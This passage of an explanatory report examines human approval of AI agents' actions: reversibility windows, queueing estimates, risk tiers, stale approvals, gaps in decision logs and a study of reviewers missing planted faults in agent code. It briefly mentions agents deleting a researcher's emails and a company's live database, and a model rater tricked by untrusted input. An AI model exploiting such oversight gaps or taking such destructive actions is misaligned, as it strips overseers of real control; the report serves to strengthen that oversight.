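That time is the reversibility window. An email to a customer has almost none. The developer can easily reverse B's refactoring until other agents build on it. She can restore the deleted column from a backup, but every invoice entered since the backup makes this more work. A forgotten review may therefore be harmless at 15:00 but create a lot of extra work by the next morning.

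Besanson uses the window to test whether human review can work at all. If a request has to wait longer, on average, than the action stays reversible, the review comes too late to be effective. The average wait comes from a queueing formula:

W = P / (cμ − λ)

Here c is the number of reviewers, μ is the number of requests each can handle per minute, λ is the number that arrive per minute, and P is the probability that a new request has to wait. In the earlier example of three agents that keep working, 75% of requests have to wait, and the formula gives the same nine minutes as before:

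W = 0.75 / (0.333 − 0.25) = 9 minutes

If the window is shorter than nine minutes, Besanson would have the organisation add reviewers, raise requests earlier, or block the action. Whatever the organisation chooses, the system must refuse any request that nobody can handle within the window. In his worked example, a manager has 600 seconds to approve, change or refuse an agent's request to place a purchase order of €50,000 or more. If the manager doesn't respond in that time, the system refuses the request.

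The average is a weak test, however. The supervisor in the example would pass it with a ten-minute window, yet 43% of requests would still be undecided when the window ended if none left the queue early. To decide 95% of requests within ten minutes, she could take on only about two an hour, even if she had nothing else to review, whereas her three agents raise 15 an hour.

The formula also doesn't account for forgotten requests, which miss almost any window even when the queue is short. This is a good reason to give each request its own deadline instead of relying on the average.

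Besanson uses "reversibility" loosely in the purchasing example. There is nothing to undo until the order is placed, so the 600 seconds are a deadline the organisation has chosen. The window applies more directly to work that has already gone ahead. Besanson also evaluated the proposal only in a simulated purchasing task, not with people.

### When supervisors switch approvals off

Refusals and stalls annoy people, and a supervisor who has lost an afternoon's work to an unanswered request may give her agents permission to do anything. A strict rule could then lead to less review than a lenient one. The evidence is thin, because *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* reports that harmless approval requests push people towards the most permissive setting, but only from a single observation.

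The usual answer is to sort requests by risk and apply the strict rule only to the few that need it. AWS suggests letting agents read data freely, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and requiring stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It recommends sorting requests by fixed rules, because a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent could be tricked into rating a dangerous request as safe.

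Pan and Hou describe such rules in a system that manages work orders for shops. Each tool starts at low, medium, high or critical risk. The system then adjusts the level for each action. For example, it adds a level if the action affects more than ten items or cannot be undone, and subtracts one if it affects a single item. Any action that ends up at high or above needs approval. If A's migration started at medium, it would rise to high because it cannot be undone.

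Of the system's 85 tools, 20 require approval. If the developer had to review the same share of her 40 daily requests, she would have about nine to remember. At a 5% rate of forgetting, she would forget about one review every two days instead of two a day. This is only an illustration, because the published share is based on the number of tools, not how often agents use them.

After sorting, she still needs a rule for the reviews she forgets, which now concern the riskiest actions. But refusal is easier to accept as the default, since it will rarely delay routine work. For B's refactoring, the team could let the agent carry on, as long as someone can reverse the merge and the review stays on a list until someone does it.

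A supervisor can also sort requests herself by giving an agent standing permission for an operation she has approved before. AWS advises limiting each permission to a specific command or resource and making it easy to withdraw. Permission for a single test command saves her dozens of interruptions, but permission for all database commands would have let A run its migration without her review.

### Approving at 17:00 what an agent asked at 14:20

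Approving a forgotten request late carries a different risk. If the developer approves A's migration at 17:00, she relies on a description of the database from 14:20, and B's changes since then may have made the migration unsafe.

Pan and Hou solve part of this problem. Their system saves the exact details of a request when it suspends an action, and uses them to carry out the action on approval. This ensures that A runs the migration the developer approved and not a revised one, but the table, the backup or the surrounding code may have changed since the request.

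*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends checking permission again at the moment of every sensitive action, especially after delays, retries and changes of context.

Besanson's design repeats the check only if the reviewer has changed the action, so an unchanged action goes ahead after approval without a second check. The deadline limits this weakness, because an approval in the purchasing example can be at most ten minutes out of date. A system that waits indefinitely needs the second check more.

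Faramesh, a commercial product, ties each approval to the state of the system when the approval was granted. The vendor's paper, *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), describes a signed permit that includes a short code calculated from that state. If the state changes, the code no longer matches and the permit stops working. In the paper's example, an agent asks to send an email and the system holds the request for a person to decide. After the state changes, the system evaluates the same request again and refuses it.

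The difficulty is deciding what counts as a change. If the code covered everything in the project, any edit by B or C would cancel the approval of A's migration, and the developer might have to approve it again all afternoon. If it covered too little, it would miss the change that mattered. For the migration, a useful check might cover four things:

- The table still has the structure that A expected.
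- A complete backup exists from after the last large change.
- No other agent is using the table.
- Nobody has changed the code that reads the table since A made the request.

If any of these fails, the system should return the request to the developer with a note of what has changed. She may forget this new review too, but if she does decide, she will be using current information.

### Records of reviews that never happened

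At the end of the hypothetical day, the decision log has 38 entries, each with a name, a time and an answer. The log looks complete, but the two forgotten reviews are missing because nobody made a decision on them. They would show up only in a list of all 40 reviews that were due.

The oversight gap is the difference between the review a process is supposed to include and the review that took place. How visible the gap is in a log depends partly on the default rule. If the system waits for an answer, the two unanswered requests may leave no entry at all. If it refuses or approves them after a deadline, the log has 40 entries, and the two automatic answers look like the developer's own unless the log records their source.

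AWS advises builders to record the reviewer, the operation, the decision, and the times of the notification and the response. A team could use the notification times to count unanswered requests, but only if the system records each time when it sends the request, not when the answer arrives. Even then, the count would miss reviews that no agent requests, such as the developer's planned review of C.

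Gaps in the records may be one reason harm from forgotten reviews is hard to document. None of these works describes an agent doing damage because its supervisor forgot a review. This is weak evidence that such damage doesn't happen, because none of them was designed to look for it.

Reid and colleagues report that data on real agent failures are scarce, because public databases include only disclosed incidents and organisations may not disclose failures that could harm their reputation. They mention two well-known incidents, in which one agent deleted a researcher's emails and another deleted a company's live database, but do not link either to an unanswered review. The closest documented harm comes from medicine, where the Houston researchers found cancers among test results that doctors had not followed up.

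### Measuring the oversight gap

Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations track, among other things, how long requests have waited, how long reviewers spend on each one, and how many planted errors they catch. If the load exceeds what reviewers can handle, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

The next table shows several measures for the invented day, taken at nine the following morning. In this example, the system waits indefinitely for each review, and the developer completed the other 38 reviews in an average of 12 minutes each.

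| Measure | Value | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the log | 38 | Reviews that nobody did |
| Average time to complete a review | 12 minutes | Reviews that are still open |
| Age of the oldest open review | 18 hours 40 minutes | Reviews that a timer has closed |
| Share of reviews owed that no person ever resolved | 5%, if she never returns to the two | Reviews that someone did carelessly |
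| Share of planted faults that reviewers catch | Needs a separate test | Kinds of fault that nobody planted |

The first two figures would reassure a manager. The third shows the problem at once and is probably the easiest to add to an existing queue. But if the system refused or approved every request still waiting after an hour, no review would look more than an hour old, so a team that uses such a rule also needs to count how many reviews the timer closed.

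A planted test item is a request with a known fault that the team slips in among the real ones. The supervisor may catch the fault, approve the request without noticing it, or never answer. The team can therefore tell forgetting from careless review, which is often impossible from a log. Reid and colleagues also propose comparing what reviewers catch in their normal working day with what they catch when they have enough time. The difference shows how much the workload reduces what they catch.

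The test needs a fair number of planted requests. If the supervisor forgets 5% of requests, a team that planted 20 would have a 36% chance of seeing none forgotten. It would need to plant about 59 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one forgotten. The system must also stop a planted request from taking effect if someone approves it.

### Reviews that miss the fault

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted faults in a coding agent's work to see whether people would find them. Each of the 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with the agent. In two of these tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

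Participants fixed the fault in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results and missed it in 43. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did at least one check beyond the required one, but many of these checks could not have exposed the fault. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it calculated a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

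In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could have revealed the fault, but in five of these they did not recognise what it meant. After 34 of the 43 misses, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a manager would have learned very little by asking them how the review had gone.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Longer reviews may catch more faults, but participants probably spent some of the extra time repairing the faults they found. Teams should therefore be careful about using review length to measure quality.

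An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a task with a failed check, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people had a correct task in between, so the difference may be misleading. If it is real, supervisors who learn that they have missed a planted item may read the next request more closely and then go back to reading as they did before.

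The success rate would differ in other work. It ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, and a real project is much larger than a single Python function. The participants also reviewed the code immediately, whereas a supervisor who returns after two hours first has to recall what she wanted from the agent.

The results can still be used to compare forgetting a review with missing a fault during one. Suppose agents produce 100 pieces of work with hidden faults like these, and the system lets unread work go ahead. If the supervisor forgets 5% of her reviews and otherwise catches faults as often as the participants did, she catches about 37, misses 58 in reviews she does, and lets 5 through in reviews she forgets. Remembering those five reviews would catch only about two more faults. If she still forgot them but caught 51% of the faults in the reviews she did, as participants did in the second half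 of the study, she would catch about 11 more.

This comparison does not apply to faults that are easy to see. Participants readily spotted a fault when a failed check revealed it, so a supervisor who forgets such a review misses a fault they would probably have caught.
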